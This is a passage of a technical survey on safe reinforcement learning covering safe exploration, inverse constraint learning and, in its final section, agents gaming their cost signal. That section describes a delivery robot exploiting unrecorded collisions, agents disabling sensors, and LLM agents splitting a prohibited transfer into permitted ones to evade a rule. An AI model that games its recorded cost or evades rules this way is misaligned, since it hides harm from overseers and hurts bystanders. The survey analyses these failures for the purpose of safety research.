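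Chow and colleagues enforce these limits in two ways. One adjusts the network's parameters, and CPO without its line search is a special case of this approach. The other changes each proposed action as little as possible to bring it within the limit. In simulated running and gathering tasks, both versions quickly brought costs below the budget, while costs under a Lagrangian method hovered around it.

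The guarantee requires accurate cost estimates, and Chow and colleagues say their neural-network versions have no provable guarantee. In a simulated navigation task with a limit on collision energy, every method they tested finished above the limit. They also ran a trained policy on a 150-kilogram robot, which drove 500 meters through an office, avoided people and sometimes stopped when it found no clear path. The robot did not learn in the office, so this is encouraging evidence about the finished policy but not about safety during learning.

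### Smooth environments

DOPE has to gather evidence about each state separately. If nearby states behave similarly, evidence about one also counts for its neighbors. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) apply this idea to a rover that must avoid steep ground. They assume that the result of each move is known, that the rover starts on safe ground, and that it has a correct limit on how fast safety can change with distance.

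Suppose a rover can safely drive on slopes of up to 29 degrees, a gradient of 0.554, and the gradient can change by at most 0.08 per grid cell. If the rover's present cell has, with high confidence, a gradient of at most 0.40, the next cell has at most 0.48 and is safe. Two cells away the gradient could be 0.56, which is over the limit, so the rover has to move one cell and measure again. It also needs a safe way back, because it could get stuck on a flat crater floor if every way out is too steep.

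This guarantee is stronger than a limit on average cost because, with high probability, it covers every step. On a map of real Martian terrain, Murali and colleagues' method had no violations and took 0.8 seconds to explore, while an older method based on Gaussian processes had one violation and took 10.7 seconds. They also report that their method certified 1,979 states as safe, nearly three times as many as the older one. But the map has only 1,600 cells, so that number cannot be a count of distinct states.

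A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every input, with less uncertainty near past data. It can describe how the environment moves from state to state, so the agent doesn't need to know this in advance. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) keeps every model of the environment consistent with the data and lets the agent use only policies that meet the budget under all of them. The agent first picks the policy in this safe set that it expects to learn most from. The new data rule out some models, which adds policies to the set. An agent that pursues only reward may never expand the set enough to include the best policy, which can lie outside the initial set.

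With high probability, the expected cost provably stays within budget in every episode if the dynamics are smooth enough and at least one policy is safe from the start. In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, the agent incurred no cost while exploring. A version that relied on the model's average prediction was unsafe but reached a higher reward.

Finding the worst model among infinitely many is usually intractable, so working versions of ActSafe approximate it. Vignola and colleagues draw a finite number of random models, require the policy to be safe under each, and tighten the budget slightly. Their proof holds only if at least one of the models is close to the truth. If a random model has a 5% chance of being close in each dimension of the state, 95% confidence that at least one is close takes about 1,200 models in two dimensions and about 480,000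 in four. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large but report that far fewer models are enough in practice.

On the pendulum and cart tasks, their method met the constraint in every episode, while relying on the average prediction led to violations in both. They also tested a neural-network version on a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a tire. Starting from recorded driving data, the car improved its reward and stayed within its limit on collision energy in three training runs. With 45 measurements as input, the number of models required by the theorem would be about 60 digits long under the same 5% assumption, so the car's results are experimental evidence with little support from the proof.

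### Learned world models

Gaussian processes become too slow for large amounts of data such as camera images. A world model is a neural network that learns to predict the agent's next observation, reward and cost, so the agent can try out actions in imagination. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) samples many imagined action sequences at each step. If enough of them have a predicted cost below the budget, the agent favors the ones among these with the highest predicted reward. Otherwise it favors the sequences with the lowest predicted cost. It carries out only the first action and then plans again. Other versions of SafeDreamer add a Lagrange multiplier or train a policy on imagined episodes.

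After two million training steps on five camera-based tasks, one of these versions had 94.3% lower costs than LAMBDA, an earlier world-model method, and similar rewards. The near-zero costs are for the final policies. Huang and colleagues report that the agent also behaves safely from the beginning of training, but they do not guarantee this.

The ActSafe paper considers it impractical to ensure safety with an untrained network and no other prior knowledge. The version of ActSafe that learns from camera images therefore first collects 200,000 steps of data, less than 5% of the total, without regard to safety, as it might under supervision. After that, it had far fewer violations than the methods it was compared with, but still had some. The paper also reports that a version of SafeDreamer generally did worse than both ActSafe and LAMBDA on safety and reward, contrary to Huang and colleagues'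 results. Each team ran the other methods in its own setup, so neither ranking is conclusive.

### Shields and action filters

A shield, or action filter, checks each action just before the agent takes it and replaces any that looks unsafe. It works with any standard learning algorithm, but As and colleagues point out that it can make exploration arbitrarily poor, because the agent may never get to try the actions it needs to learn from.

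*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter designed to prevent violations from the first step. It needs a cautious fallback policy, which might come from a simulator or recorded data. Before each action, the filter adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of what the rest of the episode will cost if the agent takes the action and then follows the fallback. The agent may take the action only if the total is below the budget; otherwise, the fallback takes over. With a budget of 25 and a cost so far of 18, the filter allows an action with a forecast of 6 (a total of 24) but not one with a forecast of 8 (a total of 26).

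The agent learns its policy in a learned model of the environment. Whenever the filter would intervene, the imagined episode ends and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that the fallback would have earned from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid triggering the filter wherever a safe alternative yields more reward. With more data, the forecasts become less pessimistic and the filter intervenes less often.

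Wendl and colleagues prove that the expected cost stays within budget in every episode with high probability, and that performance approaches the optimum. The proof relies on a strong assumption about the fallback policy. Its future cost must be no higher than that of the best feasible policy in every state, including states the fallback would never enter by itself. For example, a policy that drives slowly and safely from the depot may be unable to recover from a skid at full speed.

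This method was the only one that met the constraint throughout training on all five simulated tasks. The measured cost was generally an average over 128 episodes, so single episodes could still have exceeded the budget. On a real race car with three tires in its way, the method roughly doubled the fallback's reward over five training runs and met the constraint throughout.

### Learning only from safe behavior

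The strictest approach is to learn only from behavior that never enters an unsafe state. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) assumes that a hand-written controller or a set of recordings provides such behavior. It doesn't have to accomplish the task well, but it must be varied enough to learn from.

An agent trained this way never sees anything go wrong, so it has no evidence that unsafe actions are bad and may overestimate their value. Lim and colleagues counter this by keeping the new policy close to the original behavior $\pi_b$:

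$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_b(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\omega}\right).$$

FOCOPS uses the same form to keep an update close to the previous policy. A larger $\omega$ means more caution. Suppose the original behavior takes a safe action 99% of the time and an untested one 1% of the time, and the agent values the safe action at 5 and mistakenly values the untested one at 8. With $\omega = 1$, the new policy takes the untested action 17% of the time. With $\omega = 3$, it does so 2.7% of the time. The formula makes untested actions less likely but doesn't rule them out.

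On a small icy grid with holes, the method learned faster and more steadily than standard Q-learning from the same safe behavior. It also learned to balance a pole on a cart when the original behavior came from a controller. It did poorly with recordings and continuous actions because its estimate of the original behavior was inaccurate. Training from recordings can't cause new harm, but Lim and colleagues say the policy they fit to the recordings does not strictly guarantee safety when it runs.

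### Choosing a method

The choice depends first on what the designer can honestly claim to know.

| Known beforehand | Suitable method | Protection during learning |
|---|---|---|
| No safe policy, but a small problem | Estimation phase, as in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* | Bounded violation, then none |
| A safe policy and a short list of states | DOPE | Expected cost within budget |
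| A safe policy and smooth dynamics | ActSafe or sampled models | Expected cost within budget |
| Safe starting states, the result of every move, and how fast safety can change | Murali and colleagues' method | Every step safe |
| A fallback that works from any state, and smooth dynamics | Wendl and colleagues' filter | Expected cost within budget |
| Safe recordings only | Safe-Support Q-learning | No new risk until the policy runs |

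The guarantees in the table hold with high probability, and only if the assumptions are true. Lyapunov updates suit a designer who has a safe policy, faces a problem too large for DOPE, and can accept occasional violations. World models suit tasks with camera images as input, if the agent can make its early mistakes in a simulator or under supervision.

If a single bad episode would be a disaster, a guarantee on expected cost is too weak, even if it holds with very high probability. Of the methods in the table, only the one by Murali and colleagues limits every step, and it requires knowing where each action leads. A filter could do the same if it used a hard rule for each state instead of a cost forecast, but this requires knowing the rule.

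The starting knowledge needs as much testing as the policy learned from it. If an operator calls the long route safe after 100 trips without a collision, those trips support only the claim that the collision rate is at most 3%, which is over the budget. Supporting the 1% used in the delivery robot's calculations would take 299 such trips.

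## Learning the constraint from demonstrations

Some safety rules are easier to follow than to write down. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy et al., 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot that must not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. A human helper would take this rule for granted, and a designer could easily forget to specify it. Other rules are hard to quantify, such as keeping an off-road vehicle away from ground that would tip it over. If people can already do the task safely, an algorithm can try to infer the rule from their behavior. This approach, called inverse constraint learning, is useful when the reward is easy to specify but the constraint is not.

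### How it differs from inferring a reward

An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function that explains a demonstrator's behavior. Behavior alone does not determine a unique reward function. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behavior. Inverse constraint learning takes the reward as known and infers the constraints that kept the demonstrator from earning more of it.

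*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) argues that most tasks combine a goal with things to avoid, and that the goal is usually easy to write as a reward. Treating the reward as known also removes some ambiguity, because many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations (*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022).

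Like a cost budget, a learned ban on unsafe states still rules out the same behavior when the reward changes, while a fixed penalty may not. For safety-critical tasks, *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) recommends an explicit set of unsafe states over a penalty.

### The basic procedure

Most methods repeat the same few steps:

1. Start with a constraint that allows everything.
2. Train a policy to earn as much reward as it can under the current constraint, for example with a Lagrangian method.
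3. Compare the states and actions that the policy visits with those in the demonstrations.
4. Forbid, or make more costly, what the policy does and the demonstrator avoids.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the policy behaves like the demonstrator.

Suppose a human operator drives the delivery robot and always takes the long route, which has a reward of 6, instead of the short route, which has a reward of 10. The first trained policy takes the short route. Since the operator never takes that route, the algorithm forbids it. The second policy then takes the long route, and the procedure ends.

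The robot now copies the operator, but the algorithm has learned very little about why the operator avoids the short route. Suppose that route enters an old district, follows a narrow road and passes a school crossing. A ban on the crossing, the road or the whole district would each explain the operator's choice. Deliveries to other addresses can distinguish between these explanations.

| Delivery | What the operator does | Explanations that remain |
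|---|---|---|
| Across town | Takes the long route | Crossing, road or district |
| To a shop elsewhere in the district | Enters the district by a side street | Crossing or road |
| To a house on the road, before the crossing | Drives up the road and back the same way | Crossing |

Each new task gives the operator a reason to go somewhere new. If the operator goes there, the place is allowed, and if the operator gives up reward to avoid it, the place is probably forbidden. If no task makes a place worth visiting, the demonstrations don't show whether it is allowed.

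*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* was an early attempt to use several tasks in this way. Its algorithm samples trajectories that would earn more reward than the demonstrated ones. If the demonstrator was close to optimal, each of these trajectories must violate the unknown constraint somewhere. An integer program finds an unsafe set that fits all of them. Kim and colleagues object that such sampling is difficult in high-dimensional problems.

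### The most likely constraint

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the comparison into a calculation of probabilities. They assume that the demonstrator usually prefers better-paid trajectories but sometimes picks worse ones. Under a set of prohibitions $C$, a permitted trajectory $\xi$ with total reward $R(\xi)$ has probability

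$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\text{permitted } \xi'} e^{\beta R(\xi')},$$

and a forbidden trajectory has probability zero. A larger $\beta$ describes a demonstrator who pursues reward more consistently. The demonstrations themselves are fixed, so the only way to make them more likely is to reduce $Z(C)$. The best $C$ therefore rules out as much of the probable behavior as possible without ruling out anything the demonstrator did.

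With $\beta = 1$, an operator free to use either route would take the long one on only 1.8% of trips. The probability of five long trips in a row would be about two in a billion, compared with 1 if the short route is prohibited. A few long trips are therefore overwhelming evidence of a prohibition. But a ban on the crossing, the road or the district would remove the short route, so all three explanations have the same likelihood.

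Without further limits, forbidding everything the demonstrator did not do always gives the best fit under the formula. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by considering one small prohibition at a time, on a single state, action or feature of the environment. At each step, their algorithm adds the prohibition that rules out the most remaining probability, and stops when the next would barely improve the fit. This greedy search rules out at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another option, which is to subtract a penalty for the size of the set.

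In a grid of 81 cells, the algorithm found constraints of all three kinds from 100 simulated demonstrations. It missed a constraint against moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal lay to the right and almost no agent would have made that move anyway. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low stopping threshold, it matched the data closely but inferred many false constraints.

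Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor. They first learned a reward from people crossing the same floor when it was empty, as a baseline without the constraint. The algorithm then found the obstacle in the middle, but it also marked as forbidden three cells that were not part of it. The probability formula is exact only when actions have deterministic outcomes.

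### From lists to neural networks

Checking prohibitions one by one is impractical when states are continuous. Anwar and colleagues replace the list with a neural network $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$ that estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether an action is permitted. Let $g(\tau)$ be the change in the parameters $\theta$ that most quickly raises the network's output, on a log scale, along a whole trajectory $\tau$. Each update moves the parameters in the direction

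$$\underset{\text{demonstrations}}{\text{mean}}\ g(\tau) \;-\; \underset{\text{policy's trajectories}}{\text{mean}}\ g(\tau),$$

where the policy is the best one under the current constraint. The first term raises the network's output on what the demonstrator did, and the second lowers it on what the policy does. A further term pulls every output toward 1, so the network forbids as little as the data allow.

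A Lagrangian method trains the policy with cost $1-\zeta_\theta$ and a very small budget. A budget of zero would leave no feasible policy, because the network's output never quite reaches 1. To avoid retraining the policy after every change, the algorithm reweights and reuses old trajectories until the constraint has changed too much.

In one test, an agent earned 3 points each time it drove onto certain tiles of a rectangular track. The designers wanted it to go around the track, but an unconstrained agent scored more by stepping back and forth on one tile. After learning from demonstrations of proper laps, the agent drove around as intended. In two other tests, a simulated "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant" learned not to run into a forbidden area behind them, although running backward was easier. Both matched the demonstrator's performance.

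Anwar and colleagues then applied the ant's constraint to two new robots, a point that moves in circles and an ant with two disabled legs. Both reached expert-level performance. Constraints from two simpler learning methods also prevented violations, but they were so restrictive that the robots received less reward than robots trained without any constraint.

### One constraint for many tasks

Kim and colleagues set up inverse constraint learning as a game. One player proposes a constraint $c$ from a chosen class $\mathcal F$, and the other trains a policy. For a single task, the policy solves

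$$\text{maximize } J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le J_c(\pi_E) \ \text{ for every } c \in \mathcal{F},$$

where $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy. The constraint player looks for the $c$ on which the learner's costs most exceed the demonstrator's. If the true constraint is in $\mathcal F$, a policy that satisfies every candidate is at least as safe as the demonstrator. Kim and colleagues prove that one of the constraints proposed during the game leads to a policy with at least the demonstrator's return, and that the bound on its excess cost shrinks toward zero with more rounds. The proof ignores errors from having few demonstrations.

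The game uses the demonstrator's own cost as the budget, so it can learn partial limits as well as absolute bans. Suppose an operator follows the delivery robot's original optimum and takes the short route on 25% of trips. Scobee and Sastry's method would not infer a ban on that route, because the operator sometimes uses it. The game would limit the learner to the operator's share of short trips, so the learner's best policy would also take the short route on 25% of trips. But the game would not learn that collisions were the reason for the limit, so the limit would stay at 25% even if the short route later became twice as dangerous.

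A single task still tends to produce a constraint that forbids too much. Training usually includes a bonus for randomness, so the learner visits every reachable state now and then, and the constraint player gains by forbidding all the states that the demonstrator skipped. With $K$ tasks, the constraint player must choose a single constraint that best separates all the learners from all the demonstrators:

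$$\max_{c}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl[J_c(\pi_k) - J_c(\pi_{E,k})\bigr].$$

Forbidding a harmless state now counts against the constraint if a demonstrator visits that state in any task.

Kim and colleagues' proof that a constraint can be identified exactly requires as many distinct optimal demonstrators as there are state-action pairs, each using up the whole budget. A grid of 100 cells with four possible moves would need 400 demonstrators. They consider exact identification an unrealistic goal, because a robot needs to know the constraint only where its tasks might take it. If new tasks resemble the demonstrated ones, a number of tasks that grows with the square of the episode length is enough for good average performance across tasks, though the robot could still do badly on an unusual one.

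They tested the method on a simulated ant in a maze whose walls it could pass through at a cost of 1 per step. The ten tasks had different starting points and goals. A constraint network trained on one task inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten separate networks and combining their outputs also failed. One network trained on all ten tasks recovered most of the maze. The learners matched the demonstrators' return and safety without entering the real maze.

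### Failure or the point of no return?

Even with good coverage, the learned constraint usually forbids more than the harm. Suppose the delivery robot can slow down by at most 1 meter per second every second. At 2 meters per second it needs 2 meters to stop, so a careful operator never drives it toward the crossing at that speed from less than 2 meters away. The demonstrations contain no such states, so the algorithm forbids them along with the crossing.

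Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that this happens in general. They distinguish the failure set, where the harm has already happened, from its backward reachable tube. The tube contains every state from which the robot cannot guarantee avoiding failure under worst-case disturbances, such as wind. It always includes the failure set.

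The first part of the proof shows that the failure set and the tube can't be distinguished from safe demonstrations. A policy that never fails must stay out of the tube, because failure is unavoidable once it enters. Staying out of the tube is also enough to prevent failure, because the tube contains the whole failure set. Both constraints therefore allow exactly the same policies, and the same ones are best.

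The second part works out what an ideal algorithm learns in its first round. With nothing forbidden and a bonus for randomness, the learner visits every state with some probability. The demonstrator, who also acts somewhat randomly, visits every state outside the tube and none inside it. The best classifier for telling their states apart is

$$\hat c(s) = \log \frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{demonstrator}}(s)},$$

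where $\rho$ is how often each of them visits state $s$. This value is infinite inside the tube, where the demonstrator never goes, and finite everywhere else. The forbidden set is therefore exactly the tube.

The assumption that the demonstrator visits every safe state is strong. Using many tasks weakens it, because only the combined demonstrations have to cover those states. Any safe states they still miss also end up in the forbidden set, so the tube is the best case.

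To test the theory, Qadri and colleagues simulated a car that had to drive around a circular obstacle. An agile version could change its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5 units, and a clumsy one by up to 0.7. For each version they collected about 200 demonstrations with different starting points and goals, ran Kim and colleagues' algorithm with three random seeds, and calculated the true tube separately. The learned constraints resembled the tubes, and the clumsy car's constraint was visibly larger. The researchers attributed the remaining errors to limited coverage.

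The difference comes from how fast each car can reverse. Both cars move forward at 0.6 units unless they brake, and disturbances can push them at up to 0.6 in each direction. When facing the obstacle, the agile car can reverse at 0.9, which is fast enough to overcome the push. The clumsy car can reverse at only 0.1, so it has to stay farther from the obstacle.

### Moving a constraint to another robot

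The tube depends on what a particular robot can do, so the learned constraint does too. If the delivery robot gets brakes that slow it four times as fast, it needs only 0.5 meters to stop from 2 meters per second. The old constraint would still keep it 2 meters away at that speed, which could leave it with no permitted way through a narrow street.

A constraint learned from the robot with better brakes causes less trouble for one with weaker brakes. The constraint forbids being within 0.5 meters at 2 meters per second, within 0.125 meters at 1 meter per second, and so on down to a standstill. The weaker robot must start braking 2 meters away to satisfy all of these limits, which is where it should start. Training over whole episodes would teach it to do so.

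Qadri and colleagues agree that a constraint learned from a fully agile robot transfers well, but they say that one learned from a moderately agile robot would make a clumsy robot overcautious. This does not follow from their assumptions. They assume that the moderately agile robot's tube (the set of states from which it cannot avoid failure) lies inside the clumsy robot's tube. If the clumsy robot cannot avoid entering the smaller tube, then it cannot avoid failure either, so it gives up no safe states by avoiding that tube as well as failure itself.

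But the transferred constraint is dangerous if a filter uses it to check only the next step. The filter would let the weaker robot travel at 2 meters per second until it was 0.5 meters from the crossing, too close to stop in time.

Anwar and colleagues' successful transfers are consistent with the theory. The ant's constraint was a simple boundary in space, and they trained the point robot's network on position alone, so the learned constraint could not depend on speed. Both robots could probably also turn back close to the boundary, which would make the tube almost the same as the failure set. Qadri and colleagues note that most earlier research used agile systems like these, which hid the difference between the two sets.

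One way to recover the failure set is to learn a constraint from each of several robots with different abilities, then forbid only the states that every constraint forbids. Qadri and colleagues propose this but have not tested it. In the braking example, the states still forbidden would be the tube of the robot with the best brakes.

For a single robot, learning the tube can help because safety filters need tubes, which take a lot of computation to calculate. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses a learned constraint to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, then trains a filter on the labels. In four simulated tasks, the filter outperformed two earlier methods and came close to one trained on the true labels.

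### Rules about order

Whether a state is allowed can depend on what the agent has already done, as in the rule "stay out of the blue area until you have reached the green one". *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) learns such rules as formulas in temporal logic, which has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". Its algorithm keeps a population of formulas and repeatedly combines and alters them. A formula scores higher the more of the learners' trajectories it rules out, scores zero if it rules out any demonstration, and loses points for length. The policy's state includes a record of progress through the formula, just as an agent with a strict budget must keep track of how much it has used.

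In a navigation task with 20 demonstrations, the true rule required the agent to always stay at least 0.2 units from red areas, and to stay at least 0.25 units from blue areas until it came within 0.08 units of a green one. One learned formula had the same structure, with distances of 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081.

Transfer to new settings was harder. In a task of inserting a peg into a shallow hole, the demonstrations used holes tilted by up to 10 degrees, and the tests used tilts of 45 and 90 degrees in both directions. The policies broke the true rule in 63.3% of episodes, though usually by a small amount. Five other methods did worse, breaking it in more than 85.9% of episodes in every new setting, except for one method that often got stuck at the start of a wiping task. Much of the problem seems to come from training the policy. Cho and colleagues found that 11.2% of trajectories that obeyed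 one learned formula for the peg task broke the true rule. A real robot arm also inserted pegs into holes at three new angles, after about four hours of training for each.

### Asking for the right demonstration

Some demonstrations reveal much more about the constraint than others, so it helps if the designer can choose the tasks. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, consider a demonstrator who takes the shortest safe path, which tends to run along the edges of obstacles. Their algorithm uses a Gaussian process to estimate where those edges are and how uncertain each part of the estimate is. It then picks a start and a goal on either side of an uncertain part, so that the shortest path between them should touch it.

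With a simulated four-rotor drone, the algorithm classified 99.19% of 27,000 test points correctly, compared with 94.23% when it chose starts and goals at random. Random choices led to about seven times as many errors. On three obstacles for a simpler wheeled robot, accuracy was at least 99.56%, and random choices gave 94.92% to 99.12%. The method requires a known model of the robot's movement, and the simulated demonstrators were nearly optimal. People take less efficient paths, which reveal less about where the edges are.

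### Comparing episodes

Demonstrations can be expensive, and some people can recognize safe behavior without being able to perform it. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, instead learn a cost model from people who say which of two episodes is safer and whether each one is acceptable. The standard way to learn from such comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

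$$P(\tau_1 \text{ preferred to } \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat C(\tau_2) - \hat C(\tau_1))}},$$

where $\hat C$ is the learned cost of an episode. Li and colleagues set the budget to zero, so acceptable episodes should have negative costs and unacceptable ones positive costs.

A model can rank every episode correctly and still get the average cost wrong, which is the quantity the constraint limits. Suppose the true budget is 20, and 55% of episodes cost 10 while 45% cost 60. The average is 32.5, which is over budget. If the model gives safe episodes a cost of −2 and unsafe ones a cost of 2, its average is −0.2, and the policy appears to be within budget. Such errors are likely in practice because one accident often leads to others, so a few episodes have very high costs.

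Li and colleagues correct for this with a "dead zone" of width $\delta$, which trains the model to give unsafe episodes costs above $\delta$ instead of just above zero. If $\delta = 1$ raises the estimated costs of the unsafe episodes in the example to 3, the average becomes 0.25, and the model detects the violation. They also reward the model for spreading out its cost estimates, which gives the policy a clearer signal. The model first learns from stored comparisons, then from small batches of new ones as the policy trains.

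They compared the results with those of an agent that knew the true costs. The table shows average return, with true cost in parentheses, over five training runs.

| Task | Cost limit | True costs known | Standard comparisons | With a dead zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals | 20 | 23.5 (20.7) | 24.3 (27.0) | 23.4 (18.5) |
| Pushing a box | 35 | 4.8 (36.2) | 4.1 (41.9) | 3.2 (34.9) |
| Pressing buttons | 40 | 9.0 (38.3) | 9.0 (50.8) | 8.7 (37.5) |

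The standard model exceeded the limit by 20% to 35% on all three tasks, while the new method stayed within it. The dead zone helped less on a two-legged walking task, where the standard model also met the limit and earned a higher return.

The correction cannot recover the size of the costs, because people's answers do not include it. If 90% of episodes cost 10 and 10% cost 200, the true average is 29, but with the same learned costs of −2 and 3, the model's average is −1.5. Error-free comparisons show only which of two episodes is worse, and safety labels show only whether an episode exceeds the limit. The algorithm adjusts $\delta$ during training to match the share of unsafe episodes, but that share does not measure how bad they are. Li and colleagues also assume that people always answer correctly.

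### Learning without unsafe data

The basic procedure has a safety problem because its first policy is unconstrained. This is harmless in a simulator, but a designer may not have a good one. Some methods avoid new trials by using stored data, but those data may include behavior that broke the rule.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use only safe demonstrations. If a demonstrator could easily have earned more with a small change and didn't make it, a constraint was probably in the way. Leaving out the terms for the robot's movement, the condition for the best constrained choice is

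$$\nabla r(s,a) = \lambda\, \nabla c(s,a), \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda\, c(s,a) = 0,$$

where $c(s,a) \le 0$ means that the action is allowed. Suppose the delivery robot earns more by going faster, but its operator drives at exactly 1 meter per second near a school. The reward still has a slope at that speed, so $\lambda$ must be positive and $c$ must be zero, which means that the operator is driving at the limit.

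The algorithm also learns a model of the robot's movement near the demonstrations. It uses the model to generate slightly different trajectories that would have earned more reward, such as driving past the school at 1.2 meters per second, and treats them as examples of forbidden behavior. In simulated tasks, Zhang, Chou and Chiu report more accurate constraints and safer policies than earlier methods that learned from stored data.

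### Mistakes and habits

All of these methods assume that the demonstrator had a good reason to give up reward. Suppose the operator who avoids the short route takes it once by mistake in 100 trips. Scobee and Sastry's method could then no longer infer a ban on the route, because a ban would make that trip impossible. Cho and colleagues' method would also reject the correct formula. Kim and colleagues' single-task method would instead let the learner take the short route on 1% of trips, as the operator did.

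Kim and colleagues tested this tolerance by adding random noise to their demonstrators' actions. The algorithm no longer recovered the exact constraint, but its policy earned more reward than the noisy demonstrator and was just as safe. A mistake shared by all the demonstrators is harder to deal with. If every operator wrongly believes that the crossing is safe, they will use it in their demonstrations and the algorithm will treat it as permitted.

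Habits can cause the opposite error. Yang and Sibai point out that if an expert departs from the known task behavior for reasons unrelated to safety, the algorithm forbids safe states that the expert happened to avoid. For example, the operator might prefer the long route because it passes a café. If the café is worth 5 units of reward, the long route is worth 11 to the operator and the short route 10, so no constraint is needed to explain the choice. But the algorithm is given only the official rewards, 6 for the long route and 10 for the short one, so it infers a constraint that doesn't exist, and more trips by the same operator will only strengthen that inference.

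Changing the reward can help distinguish a habit from a rule. If the reward for the short route were 12, an operator who only wanted coffee would switch to it. An operator who still refused the route at a reward of 100 would probably have a stronger reason, and the designer could then ask what it was.

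## Testing whether the agent games the cost signal

A constrained agent learns from recorded cost, which can differ from the harm that people care about. Where the two differ, training can favor behavior that keeps the recorded cost low while the harm continues. This is gaming the cost signal, a form of specification gaming or reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the written objective in a way its designers did not intend. It doesn't require any plan to deceive. If a policy happens to do harm that isn't recorded, the recorded cost doesn't rise, and training reinforces the behavior if it earned reward.

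### How harm escapes the record

| Why the recorded cost stays low | Delivery robot example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gave the harm a cost | The robot parks across wheelchair ramps, but only collisions have a cost |
| The sensor misses the harm | The bumper doesn't register a soft blow to someone's leg |
| A learned cost model is wrong | A network trained on daytime video rates a collision at night as harmless |
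| The harm comes later or happens to others | A cyclist swerves to avoid the robot and hits a car |
| The agent affects the recording | Driving through mud covers the camera that counts collisions |

The last row may be the hardest to fix. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes a "Goodhart regime", in which the evaluation is fixed and the agent shifts its effort toward whatever the evaluation covers, from a "Campbell regime", in which the agent's behavior changes how much the evaluation covers. Designers can improve results in the Goodhart regime by measuring more, but in the Campbell regime the agent may disable a new sensor too. The paper's claims about the Campbell regime are conjectures.

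Language-model agents can also follow a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that split a prohibited transfer into several permitted ones without being prompted to evade the rule.

An agent can use its whole cost budget without gaming the cost signal. A robot that takes the short route on 25% of trips has about 20 collisions per thousand trips, all recorded and within the limit. If that is too many, the remedy is a lower budget. But if the agent is gaming the signal, a lower budget doesn't help and can make the problem worse.

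### A route with no recorded collisions

Suppose the city opens a path through a park. The path is quick, so the reward is 12, but it is crowded, and the robot collides on 8% of trips. The collisions are soft, and the bumper registers none of them.

| Route | Reward per trip | Recorded cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Long | 6 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Park | 12 | 0 | 0.08 |

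The park route has the highest reward and the lowest recorded cost, so the optimal constrained policy always takes it. On that route the robot has about 80 collisions per thousand trips, four times the budget. But the recorded cost is 0.02 under budget at each update, so if training starts with $\lambda = 100$ and a step size of 1000, each update lowers $\lambda$ by 20 and it reaches zero after five. Final violation, cost rate and excess-only regret are also zero, and every dashboard shows that the robot complies.

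With a working bumper, the robot would never take the park route. At a penalty of 100 per collision, that route is worth $12 - 8 = 4$, while the short and long routes are each worth 5.

A better training algorithm would only find the park route sooner. A stricter budget would make the route look even better, since it is the only route that appears feasible with a budget of zero.

A sensor that misses only some collisions causes a less obvious problem. The table shows the best policy according to the recorded costs.

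| Share of park collisions recorded | Trips through the park | Recorded cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0 | 0.08 |
| 25% | 100% | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 33% | 0.02 | 0.033 |
| 75% | 20% | 0.02 | 0.024 |
| 90% | 0% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

When the bumper records half of the park collisions, the best policy mixes the long and park routes, which tie at $\lambda = 200$. The recorded cost is exactly on budget and the multiplier is well above zero, as they would be if the constraint worked, but the true cost is two-thirds over budget.

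### Do constraints only move the problem?

The park example illustrates the earlier objection that constraints only move the specification problem from the reward to the cost. According to Ray and colleagues, many alignment researchers want to learn objectives from human data because they expect hand-written safety rules to fail. A rule may leave out some unsafe behavior or accidentally encourage harm, and the recorded cost in the park does both.

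*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a mistake in its reward. On this view, a designer who adds a constraint has to get both the reward function and the cost function right.

Ray and colleagues reply that an agent can also learn the cost from human data. They conjecture that agents will meet safety requirements more robustly if those requirements are separate from the reward. Their experiments did not test this conjecture with faulty costs, because the simulator always recorded the specified costs correctly.

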